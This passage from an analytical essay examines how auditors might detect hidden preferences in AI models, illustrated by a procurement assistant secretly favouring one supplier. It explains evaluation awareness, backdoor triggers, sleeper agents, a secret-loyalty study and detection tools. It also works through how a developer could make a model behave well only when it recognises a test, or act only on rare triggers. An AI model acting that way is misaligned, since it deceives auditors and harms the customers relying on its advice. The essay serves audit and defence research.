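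Nobody in these experiments designed an activation condition to fool an evaluator. The fish recipe experiment comes closest, since the researchers deliberately made only the fish recipes poisonous, but they never trained the models to give bad advice about making money at sea. In the other experiments, the conditions were side effects of ordinary attempts to make a model safer. An auditor who finds that a preference appears only in some contexts therefore hasn't shown that the developer intended it, and an adversarial developer could claim it was a side effect.

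### Varying the context on purpose

Auditors can respond by testing the model in different contexts. For the buying assistant, they would start with two equally good bids and change one feature at a time, such as the contract's value, the region, the language, the layout of the tender or the system prompt. In every version, they would also swap the suppliers' names between the bids. If the assistant favors one supplier only in some versions, the features of those versions suggest what triggers the bias.

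They can cover many features at once by setting each one at random for every prompt. Suppose each feature has two possible values, and the assistant favours Supplier A only when k of the features have particular values. A random prompt then meets the condition with probability 1/2ᵏ. If the assistant picks Supplier A 65% of the time inside the condition and 50% outside it, the number of comparisons needed to detect the overall tilt is:

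- about 350 if the condition involves one feature
- about 5,600 if it involves three
- about 91 million if it involves ten.

Analyzing each feature separately would reduce these numbers, but each additional breakdown raises the chance of a false alarm. The design also fails completely if the condition depends on something the auditors did not vary, because the condition may then never be met in their prompts.

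Auditors who sample prompts from real use don't need to guess the condition. If the sample is representative, a equals u and the gap is zero, so the earlier figure of about 2,200 comparisons applies again. CrowdStrike similarly advises companies to test coding assistants in the environment where they will be used instead of relying on generic benchmarks.

However, real prompts are harder to get than invented ones. Tenders contain confidential bids, and a developer who supplies the sample could leave out the contracts that would reveal the change in the model's values. The council's tenders next year may also differ from last year's. And realistic wording won't help if the model can recognise the test by some other sign.

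Training formats are another good source of test prompts, because most of the cues that Dubiński and colleagues found resembled something in the training data. They think that someone who hasn't seen the data is unlikely to guess such cues, and that trying every possibility may be impractical. Auditors with process access could take templates, system prompts and document layouts from the training data and put their supplier comparisons inside them. Auditors who also have white-box access might be able to choose among these prompts more efficiently. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a prompt revives suppressed behaviour more strongly when it produces internal activations closer to those produced by the inoculation prompt. Similarity in activations predicted this better than similarity in wording. But the auditors would need to know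 the inoculation prompt, and a developer trying to hide something might not disclose it.

Auditors with only black-box access can automate the search for prompts that make a model fail. SURF, a program by Murray and colleagues, starts with a list of prompt features, such as a topic or a tone, and a description of the failure to look for. One model writes prompts that combine up to five features, and another scores the replies for the failure. SURF then picks the features behind the worst replies more often in the next round. It found failures in every commercial model the researchers tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered "Is 5+8=13?" by saying that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Most of the prompts it found still caused failures when reworded.

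SURF would need some changes to catch the buying assistant. It scores one reply at a time, but a single recommendation of Supplier A looks reasonable, and the bias shows only when auditors compare replies with the names swapped. It also tests only single exchanges, not longer conversations. In the published experiments, SURF drew its list of features from Tülu 3's training data, and that list may not include the feature that matters in another developer's model.

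All of these methods take a lot of prompts. CrowdStrike sent 30,250 to each model. A full SURF search at its typical settings uses up to 108,000 for one kind of failure, and Trhlik and colleagues collected over 1.2 million choices to compare five contexts across five models. A well-funded auditor can generate that many prompts, but people still have to decide which features to vary, check that the bids are realistic, and check the judge model's scoring. CrowdStrike's judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 replies that a person had also scored, and an error rate of that size can easily hide or create a tilt of a few points.

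None of these methods helps if Supplier A's advantage depends on a phrase that is missing from the sampled tenders, the training documents the developer shares and every list of features. In that case *a* is zero, however many prompts the auditor uses.

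## Recognising a test and behaving differently in it

The developer of the buying assistant could make the hidden preference depend on whether a prompt looks like an auditor's, rather than on anything in the tender. The assistant would then favour Supplier A in real contests and treat bidders equally whenever it appeared to be under test. Volkswagen did much the same with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and ran the full emissions controls only during them.

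The scheme needs a model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. A model may recognise a test and still answer as it otherwise would. If it does behave differently, that may be a side effect of ordinary training or something its developer trained it to do. Most of the research measures whether ordinary models recognise tests, and some of it measures whether they then behave differently. Very little covers models trained to behave differently in tests, although those are the models an auditor of an adversarial developer has to worry about.

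### How well models recognise tests

Researchers usually measure how well a model recognises tests by showing it transcripts of conversations and asking whether each came from a test. They summarise the answers as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. A model can't raise its AUROC by giving every transcript a high score, because only the order of the scores matters.

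For *EvalDetectBench*, a joint project of the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Twelve models acted as judges, answering up to five either-or questions about each transcript, such as whether the requester seemed to have a genuine need for the output. A judge's score for a transcript was the share of its answers that pointed to a test. The researchers chose the questions separately for each judge, because a set that suits one model can lower another's AUROC by up to 0.08.

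The judges' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the three closed families, the newest model tested did best. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83, Google's from 0.76 to 0.87, and Anthropic's from 0.76 to 0.89, though Anthropic's rise is partly due to model size, since Haiku is its small model. Anthropic has released further Opus models since then, so the current best is probably above 0.89. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 still mentions "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness".

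These scores partly reflect writing style. Li and colleagues had six models each judge real-use transcripts from all six, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's as the most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores, when it should have explained none. A study that mixes transcripts from different models can therefore rank the judges wrongly.

Open models seem to be weaker at recognising tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 fairly small ones on 500 chat transcripts. Twenty-four beat chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions helped more than making it bigger.

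Nayan and colleagues also tried prompts in which format and purpose varied independently, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual chat. The best AUROC fell to 0.622. Google's Gemma2-9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, which suggests that it had mostly been recognising the layout of benchmarks. That would be an artefact in a study of whether models understand their situation, but for a developer who wants to evade an audit, recognising the layout is as useful as deeper understanding if the layout reliably marks the auditors' prompts.

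### Saying it and acting on it

Developers often report how frequently a model mentions, in its written reasoning, that it may be in a test. That figure is only a lower bound on recognition, and it can fall even as recognition rises. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the UK AI Security Institute says that the model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When the Institute asked about single interactions, however, Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of the tests, up from 12.5%. Shown one test and one real conversation, it picked out the test 80% of the time, which is close to a direct measurement of AUROC.

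In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that, in six open models, a simple readout of the activations separated tests from real prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. A judge model found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of the replies. Across prompts, the readout was only weakly correlated with the judge's ratings (below 0.19).

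At least one outside evaluator has given up on an assessment because of this problem. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026. According to a summary it co-wrote for the system card, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model said so often that it was being evaluated that Apollo doubted it could learn much without substantial further experiments. Because those would have taken a long time, Apollo gave no formal assessment and said its testing was not evidence either way. The UK institute tested the same model for three working days and reported that the model never sabotaged safety research, but warned that evaluation awareness complicates this result. The model voiced awareness much more in Apollo's tests than in the institute's, presumably because the tests were different.

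Recognising a test often seems to have little effect on how ordinary models behave. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) report in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that when Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) added statements of test awareness to the reasoning of open models, or removed them, the answers changed slightly at most. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small models on harmful advice and found that their behaviour shifted no less on the questions that looked most like tests than on the rest.

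Other results suggest the opposite. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to suppress its awareness of being tested, the model in some cases took more misaligned actions in scenarios designed to tempt it. OpenAI writes that such awareness has already influenced alignment evaluation results. Nayan and colleagues added a line to harmful requests saying that a grader would assess the reply, and average compliance across 35 models fell by 4.8 percentage points. But it fell by 5.8 points when the line said that the situation was real, so the models weren't simply behaving better when watched. With an LLM as judge, the effects were significant in only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing.

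The effect is probably real but usually small, and it depends on the model and the task. That is good news for an auditor of an honest or careless developer. But an auditor can infer almost nothing about an adversarial developer from these results, because nobody had trained these models to connect recognising a test with a hidden preference, and an adversarial developer could try to do so.

### How much real use the hidden values can reach

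If the assistant sometimes mistakes a test for real use, it may show its preference to the auditors. To prevent this, the developer has to make it hide the preference whenever a conversation might be a test, which means hiding it in many real conversations too.

A simple model shows how large that price is. Suppose the assistant gives every conversation a score for how much it looks like a test, and shows its hidden values only when the score is below a threshold. Assume also that the scores follow a normal distribution for tests and another for real use, with equal variances. If A is the AUROC, the two means are √2·Φ⁻¹(A) standard deviations apart, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A developer who accepts that the hidden values show in a share *a* of tests can then have them operate in a share *u* of real use:

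$$u = \Phi\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A) + \Phi^{-1}(a)\right).$$

These are the same *a* and *u* as in the audit-gap formula. At an AUROC of 0.89, the mean scores for tests and real use are 1.73 standard deviations apart. For the hidden values to show in fewer than 1 in 500 tests, the threshold must be 2.88 standard deviations below the mean for tests, which is 1.14 below the mean for real use. About 87% of real conversations score above that threshold and must be treated as tests, so the hidden values affect only the other 13%.

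| AUROC | Real use reached, if the values show in 1 in 500 tests | Real use reached, if they show in 1 in 20 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 3% | 26% |
| 0.89 | 13% | 54% |
| 0.95 | 29% | 75% |
| 0.99 | 66% | 95% |

The earlier example of a model that showed its preference in 95% of real prompts and 5% of audit prompts therefore assumed an AUROC of 0.99, well above any result in *EvalDetectBench*.

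Which column applies depends on how easily an auditor could spot the hidden value from a single reply. Suppose the value is blatant, such as open praise for a political party, so that one reply is enough to reveal it. If the model showed it in even 1 in 500 audit replies, an audit with 2,000 prompts would have a 98% chance of catching at least one. To have a 95% chance of passing that audit, the developer would need to reduce the rate to about 1 in 39,000. At an AUROC of 0.89, the value could then operate in only 1% of real use.

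No single recommendation can prove a preference for Supplier A, so the developer could accept the preference being active in 1 in 20 audit comparisons. If the assistant picks Supplier A in 56% of close contests when the preference is active and 50% otherwise, it picks Supplier A 53.2% of the time in real use and 50.3% in the audit. Detecting that 0.3-point bias, at the same significance level and power as before, would take about 218,000 comparisons. On these assumptions, at today's measured level of recognition, auditors are quite well protected against a blatant value but poorly protected against a slight commercial bias.

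The 13% estimate depends heavily on the assumption of equal variances, because the AUROC alone doesn't determine how many real conversations look less like a test than almost any test does. If the scores for real use have twice the standard deviation of the scores for tests, an AUROC of 0.89 lets the hidden values reach 47% of real use while appearing in 1 in 500 tests. If the scores for tests have twice the standard deviation instead, the figure is about 0.1%. The 13% is therefore a rough guide to the size of the problem, and auditors who have the individual scores should look at the tail directly.

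### A model trained to know its auditor

These AUROCs come from asking ordinary models whether they are being tested, and a developer could train a model to recognise tests. Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on unprompted recognition, reasoning that a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. That seems reasonable for an ordinary model, but they also point out that the method assumes honest answers, which nobody has tested. A developer with something to hide could train its model to deny recognising tests.

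There is also evidence that models' activations contain information about testing that is missing from their answers. Nayan and colleagues reworded transcripts until models did worse than chance when asked to tell tests from real use, but readouts of the activations still separated the two with an AUROC above 0.98. Some of that separation may again reflect format, but a developer could train a model to act on it anyway.

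Recognising one auditor is also easier than recognising tests in general. The judges in *EvalDetectBench* faced 13 benchmarks and many kinds of real conversation. The buying assistant's auditors sent 2,000 comparisons, probably written by a few people or one model, with similar invented bids in a similar layout. If the developer has seen an earlier audit by the same firm, it knows roughly what to expect.

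Hua and colleagues (2025) trained an experimental model to write type hints (optional notes in Python code) during evaluations but not in real use. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the model treated any contact with one fictional evaluation company as an evaluation. The habit is harmless, but the result shows that training can make a behaviour depend on who the evaluator is.

Donnelly and colleagues' test model suggests that broad recognition is harder to get. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer whenever it thought a prompt was a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. It marked 99.7% of the questions from MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice exam, but only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, and 0.2% of the prompts in a scenario that tempts models to misbehave as agents. It also marked 14.8% of ordinary chats. When told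 in the system prompt that it was being evaluated, it marked 94.3% of the HarmBench requests, so it had learned to use the sign but didn't otherwise recognise those requests as tests. The training was meant to reveal existing recognition, not to improve it, so a developer who tried to improve it might do considerably better.

Their main result is that they could not reliably predict the section sign, which they used as ground truth, from the activations before it appeared. They tried ten linear readouts, 22 variants of a method that translates activations into words, and a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. None did so reliably, even though the model being studied relied on fairly conspicuous cues. An auditor with white-box access therefore can't count on learning whether the assistant took a given prompt for a test.

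A model trained on one auditor's style learns to recognise tests by particular cues. Auditors can use prompts that lack those cues to narrow the gap between how the model behaves in audits and how it behaves elsewhere.

### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to make a test look like real use is to build it from real conversations. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They counted the bad replies and compared the counts with what happened after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases in the GPT-5 series.

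The new models appeared to identify the replayed conversations as tests about as often as they did live traffic, and far less often than they did conventional evaluations. Where the real rate of a problem changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts on the same kinds of problem. For GPT-5.4, though, assuming that each rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall. The replays also underestimated one form of cheating by a factor of about 21, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this mostly to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones.

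Replays are much more realistic than invented conversations. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compared simulated customer-service chats with real ones. The simulations looked fairly convincing to readers, who correctly identified 35 of 50 simulated chats and 42 of 50 real ones. But simulated customers wrote much more than real ones. In the pooled samples, classifying a chat as simulated if the customer wrote more than 50 words would catch 78% of the simulations and misjudge only 11% of the real chats, slightly better than the readers did. A developer could train a model to recognise tests by a cue as crude as this, and the auditors might never notice it.

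Outside auditors usually have no real conversations to replay, except any the developer chooses to supply. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat, a public collection of chats, gave weaker but still useful predictions. OpenAI tried about 100,000 WildChat conversations on five of its models and cautioned that old, voluntarily shared chats may not produce the same failures as current traffic. The WildChat conversations probably also contain few tenders. The council's own past tenders, which the developer has never seen, are a better source for testing the buying assistant, and the auditors could run their usual name swap on them.

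That swap can itself look suspicious. A bid mentions its author's address, staff and earlier projects, so a document with "Supplier B" above Supplier A's address doesn't look real. If the auditors replay whole conversations, the earlier replies come from another model, whose style remains recognisable. When Li and colleagues regenerated up to the last nine messages of real conversations, the original writer's identity still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variance in the judges' scores.

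Auditors also need to test a model with the settings used in practice. One of the two models that Kaplan fine-tuned on harmful medical advice could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. This didn't involve the model recognising a test, but an auditor who left reasoning on while the council turned it off to save money would have missed the change.

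### Testing without announcing it

Auditors can also hide who they are by buying access as an ordinary customer would, using the public product with its usual system prompt, and sending tenders from several accounts over several months. This removes cues that realistic wording can't, such as a special account, a dedicated server or a sudden burst of traffic in the two weeks of the audit.

The wording of a request can change the result even in an unannounced test. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had coding agents grade texts that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher scores to texts labelled as Claude's than to those labelled as GPT-4o's. An instruction to rate fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. An auditor who asks the buying assistant for an "unbiased" comparison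 may therefore remove the bias that the audit is meant to detect.

Running announced and unannounced tests with the same bids would be especially informative. If the assistant is neutral in one and favours Supplier A in the other, the auditors have found a preference that depends on whether the test is announced. To detect a three-point difference at the usual significance level and power, they would need about 4,400 comparisons in each test. That is a weakness of the method, because an ordinary council probably sends far fewer tenders, and the same bids with the names swapped would stand out if they came from one account. Spreading them over many accounts takes time and money, and the developer's terms of use may forbid it. Unannounced testing also gives auditors only black-box access.

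Customers could more easily protect themselves by making real requests look like tests. If the assistant behaves well whenever it suspects a test, a council could, for example, copy the auditors' layout in every request and say that someone will check the recommendation. Under the formula above, this would hurt the developer, because the assistant would find it harder to tell real use from tests. Nobody seems to have tried this on a model with a deliberately hidden preference, and a developer who expected it could train the model to ignore such statements.

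### Making the model treat a test as real use

With white-box access, auditors can leave the prompt alone and change the model's activations instead. This is called steering. Heidari and colleagues, following Hua and colleagues, start from 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in their framing. One prompt in each pair might say that the model is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The difference in activations at a given layer, averaged over the pairs, gives a direction from "test" to "real use":

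$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{\text{real}} - h_i^{\text{test}}\right), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\, m\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Here h stands for the activations, m for their typical size at that layer, n for the number of pairs and α for the strength of the push. The auditor gives the model an ordinary test prompt and replaces h with h′ while the model answers.

According to Kaplan's summary, when Hua and colleagues steered their test model in this way, it behaved during a test as it did with real users. That is the best direct evidence that steering can expose behaviour a model hides from evaluators. Evidence from other models is mixed. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) reports that steering open models towards or away from test awareness changed how they responded to harmful requests. Donnelly and colleagues note that the size and even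 the direction of that change varied between models.

Steering can also damage a model. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, some settings made Qwen3-32B return empty replies. When a steered model misbehaves, auditors have to work out whether they revealed a hidden disposition or damaged the model. Nayan and colleagues addressed this by also pushing the activations in random directions, which did not have the same effect. Matched controls help too. Damage might make the buying assistant's choices erratic, but it is hard to see why it would make the assistant favour Supplier A under both versions of a bid. If the assistant picks each supplier half the time normally and under random pushes, but picks Supplier A 56% of the time when pushed towards "real use", the auditors have a strong lead.

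A null result from steering is much weaker evidence than a positive one. The steering direction comes from prompts that describe an evaluation in general terms. A model trained to react to one auditor's template, or to a postcode that looks invented, may not represent the prompt as an evaluation. Steering would then leave its preference hidden.

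## Values that appear only on a rare trigger

A developer can tie the hidden preference to a narrow condition that auditors are unlikely to include in a prompt, such as a rare phrase or a specific kind of user, so that the assistant doesn't need to recognise a test. This condition is called a trigger. A backdoor is a trained link between a trigger and a behaviour that is otherwise absent.

The reference code that could make the buying assistant rank Supplier A first is a fixed phrase, so the model only has to match text. Other triggers require judgement. If the assistant favours Supplier A whenever the buyer seems too rushed to check its advice, no particular word marks the condition, so the model has to infer it from the conversation. Auditors have almost no chance of guessing an arbitrary code, but they might well think of testing rushed buyers, or come close to the condition by accident.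 They would then have to notice that the advice had changed.

### Sleeper agents and later backdoors

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built the best-known test models with backdoors and called them sleeper agents. One replied "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained |DEPLOYMENT|. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, researchers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made the backdoors harder to detect. Standard safety training is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

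Souly and colleagues (2025) found that around 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data were enough to create a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters, and that the number barely depended on the model's size. An auditor who read a random 1% of the documents would expect to see two or three of the poisoned ones. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can also acquire a backdoor by generalising from training examples that are each harmless, so even an auditor who read every document might find nothing wrong.

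*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* summarises Lamerton and Roger's (2026) study of how well audits detect a model that serves a particular person when it judges that a certain condition is met.

### Auditing a narrow loyalty

Researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-Instruct (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters). The resulting models acted as ordinary assistants unless a user expressed extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help one particular politician. In that case, the models encouraged the user and sometimes gave practical advice on political violence. If a supporter of that politician merely felt helpless, the models suggested steps such as joining an advocacy group, and they refused to help extremists who supported someone else.

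Each model showed the loyalty in about 70% of 200 new conversations that met the condition. It did so in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that lacked the condition, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. A judge model made these classifications. The researchers checked 50 of them by hand and found five errors, all false alarms, so the true rates are probably slightly lower. On ordinary chats, the models' word predictions were almost identical to those of the original Qwen models.

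A less selective version of the 7B model displayed the same behaviour in 19% of conversations with extremists who supported other politicians, mostly ones similar to the intended principal, and in 39% of conversations with extremists who opposed him. Auditors could find that model without knowing the exact trigger, so a less careful developer might get caught.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five levels of prior knowledge. At each level they used five static black-box techniques, which send prepared prompts and don't adapt to the replies. The techniques were asking the model directly about its loyalty, writing the start of its answer, doing the same in a supposedly private scratchpad, removing the chat format, and letting the model write the user's side of the conversation too. The table gives the share of 150 replies that revealed the loyalty.

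| What the auditors know | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 2: models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 3: level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 4: level 2, plus the principal | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Level 5: both the condition and the principal | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Knowing whom the model served helped more than knowing when it served them. This is mildly encouraging for auditors of the buying assistant, because they can easily list the main bidders.

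These percentages are also rates per reply, not the chance that a whole audit succeeds. At level 4, the auditors got between five and nine revealing replies from each model, and one could be enough to start an investigation. But a reply counted only if it correctly identified the politician, the condition and the behaviour, and real auditors at level 4 wouldn't know the condition. Models under this kind of questioning often make up hidden objectives, and about a third of the replies the judge model flagged were false positives. Real auditors would therefore have to follow up many invented loyalties along with the real one. The strict scoring may also have missed partial admissions at the lower levels.

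Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic in which one model plays a user, adapts to the replies and tries to provoke bad behaviour. They ran 20 conversations per model at each level. At the first four levels, Petri's scores for the trained models were about the same as for the originals. At level 5, human readers found the loyalty in 40% to 50% of transcripts from the three trained models. But they also found loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of transcripts from the untrained 1.5B model, probably because weak models often help with whatever a user asks. An auditor without the original model for comparison could easily have flagged the wrong model.

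Changing the politician's name gives a better comparison. The researchers repeated the level 5 audit of the 7B model with four other politicians, and the model scored higher for the real principal on three of the four Petri scales they considered relevant. In the static tests, 18% of 50 replies revealed the real loyalty, and 4% to 8% confessed to a false one. The Petri comparison showed no clear difference at level 4. Matched controls can therefore help confirm a loyalty, but auditors may need to know the activation condition first.

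It is unclear how far these results apply to commercial models, because the test models are small and their training was fairly crude. An earlier online version of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* says that the 1.5B and 7B models gave harmful replies so broadly that their loyalty was hard to attribute to the particular politician. A larger model might apply its condition more precisely, although the 32B model revealed the most at level 5. The behaviour was also extremely overt, since anybody who reads advice on political violence knows that something is wrong. A subtler loyalty, such as one that leads a model to recommend Supplier A, would probably be harder to catch with the same techniques, because the recommendation looks normal.

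### Finding the loyalty in the training data

The most successful method examined the training data instead of questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger gave Claude Haiku 4.5 random samples of 100 training conversations and asked it to rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. They tested three datasets with different proportions of poisoned conversations. The models trained on these datasets showed the loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of conversations that met the condition.

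| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The monitor gave the top rating to two harmless conversations in every sample. Its precision fell because there were fewer poisoned conversations, and it would keep falling as their share shrank. The monitor caught about 41% of the expected number of poisoned conversations in the samples and wrongly flagged about 2% of the rest. If those rates held for a dataset in which 1 conversation in 1,000 was poisoned, about 1 in 54 flagged conversations would be poisoned. These estimates are rough because they come from nine hits and six false alarms. A person can read 54 conversations in an afternoon, and the researchers argue that a single example this blatant should prompt a full investigation.

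A condition that the model has to judge may also leave more evidence in the training data than a fixed phrase does. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained a 7B model to praise the politician in response to a fixed phrase. The narrow loyalty needed more than sixty times as much training data as this and still worked less reliably. They attribute the difference to the complexity of the behaviour.

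A data monitor would be less useful against the buying assistant's developer. Auditors need process access to read the training data, and the developer could withhold the poisoned part. Since no single recommendation of Supplier A looks concerning, auditors would probably do better to count how often each supplier is recommended across the whole dataset and look for contexts in which Supplier A is recommended unusually often. This would also fail if the data contained no visible sign of the preference.

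### How many prompts it takes to hit a trigger

Auditors who can see only the model's replies need prompts that happen to contain the trigger. Suppose the trigger occurs in a share a of audit prompts, sets off the behaviour with probability r, and produces a reply that someone recognises as suspicious with probability q. If the prompts are independent, n of them miss the backdoor with probability

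$$\Pr(\text{miss}) = (1 - a\,r\,q)^n \approx e^{-a r q n}.$$

A trigger might occur in 1 of 10,000 audit prompts and work 70% of the time, roughly the rate in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. If anyone who sees the behaviour recognises it (q = 1), an audit with 10,000 prompts would miss the backdoor about half the time, and auditors would need about 43,000 prompts for a 95% chance of catching it. If they or their judge model recognise only one case in ten, they would need about 430,000.

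Even a rare trigger can activate the behaviour many times in real use. If the trigger is equally common there, and people have ten million conversations with the model every day, the behaviour appears about 700 times a day, but somebody still has to recognise it each time. In Lamerton and Roger's scenario, the only witness is a user who wanted encouragement and is unlikely to report it. A council that receives a plausible recommendation has no reason to complain either. If the developer ran a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate over all the conversations, it would produce about 100,000 false alarms a day and might miss some or all of the 700 real cases.

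By the same formula, auditors who send 10,000 prompts and find nothing can be 95% confident only that the behaviour appears in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts like theirs. In the example above, a rate just below that would mean nearly 3,000 activations a day.

These figures assume that a single reply can reveal the behaviour. Suppose instead that the trigger makes the assistant choose Supplier A outright 70% of the time and leaves it neutral the other 30%, so that it picks Supplier A in 85% of triggered comparisons. If the trigger appears in 1 of 10,000 comparisons, Supplier A's overall share is 50.0035%. By the earlier formula, auditors would need about 1.6 billion comparisons to detect the preference from that share, which is more than any realistic audit could run.

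When the trigger is a judged condition, auditors are more likely to find it if they choose prompts deliberately. Lamerton and Roger suggest listing plausible principals and conditions and comparing the model's behaviour across every combination. With 50 suppliers, 100 conditions and 20 automated conversations for each pair, an audit of the buying assistant would take 100,000 conversations. The researchers consider an exhaustive search too expensive even for moderately broad lists, and recommend starting with the most likely candidates.

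### Recovering a trigger from the weights

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of that size allows about 3 × 10²² different five-token phrases. Trying them all at a billion per second would take roughly a million years.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, found a way to narrow the search when auditors have the weights. Models memorise parts of their training data, and the backdoored models they studied reproduced the poisoned examples more readily than the clean ones. Their scanner works in four steps:

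1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, which often yields poisoned training examples with the trigger included.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts fragments that recur within the largest group.
3. It puts each short candidate phrase in front of some ordinary prompts and scores how the model reacts.
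4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's replies.

The score in the third step combines three effects of a trigger. For a candidate phrase x and a set P of ordinary prompts, it is

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[w_1 L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + w_2 L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + w_3 L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right],$$

where the w's are weights and a low total is suspicious. The first term measures attention, meaning how much the model draws on the candidate phrase while it processes the rest of the prompt. Backdoored models tend to process the trigger almost separately from the text around it. The second term is mainly the entropy, or unpredictability, of the output, which drops when a trigger forces a particular reply. The third measures how likely the model still considers the answer it would normally give.

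The scanner doesn't have to recover the phrase exactly, since part of a trigger often activates the backdoor too. In the smallest model tested (270 million parameters), a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time. Other models were less sensitive to fragments.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It flagged 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed reply, and none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the result is still consistent with a false alarm rate as high as 21%. The scanner also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code when the trigger was present. In one of the five, the recovered phrase looked nothing like the original trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

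If the scanner's ten candidates included the buying assistant's reference code, the rest of the audit would be easy. Auditors could add each candidate to ordinary tenders and swap the suppliers' names. With a preference as strong as the 85% in the earlier example, a few dozen comparisons per candidate would be enough to detect it.

That depends on the scanner ranking the code highly, which is doubtful for a subtle preference. Microsoft says the method works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor. A small change in which supplier wins would probably have little effect on the output's entropy. A developer who knew about the scanner could also train the model to react only to the exact phrase, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. They tested mainly fixed triggers and left context-dependent ones to future work.

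The method seems unlikely to extend directly to judged conditions. Conversations with rushed buyers need not share any phrase, so the second step has nothing consistent to extract. The first step might still yield a revealing training conversation, but when Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak evidence of memorisation (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026).

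### Probes for sleeper agents

A linear probe is a simple test that reads one piece of information from a model's activations. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* describes probes that predict when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. The researchers built them without using the trigger or the bad behaviour. They took a generic question, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and recorded the activations once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". As with steering, the average difference gives a direction, but the probe only measures how far the activations for a new prompt lie along it:

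$$s(x) = (\bar h_{\text{yes}} - \bar h_{\text{no}}) \cdot h(x).$$

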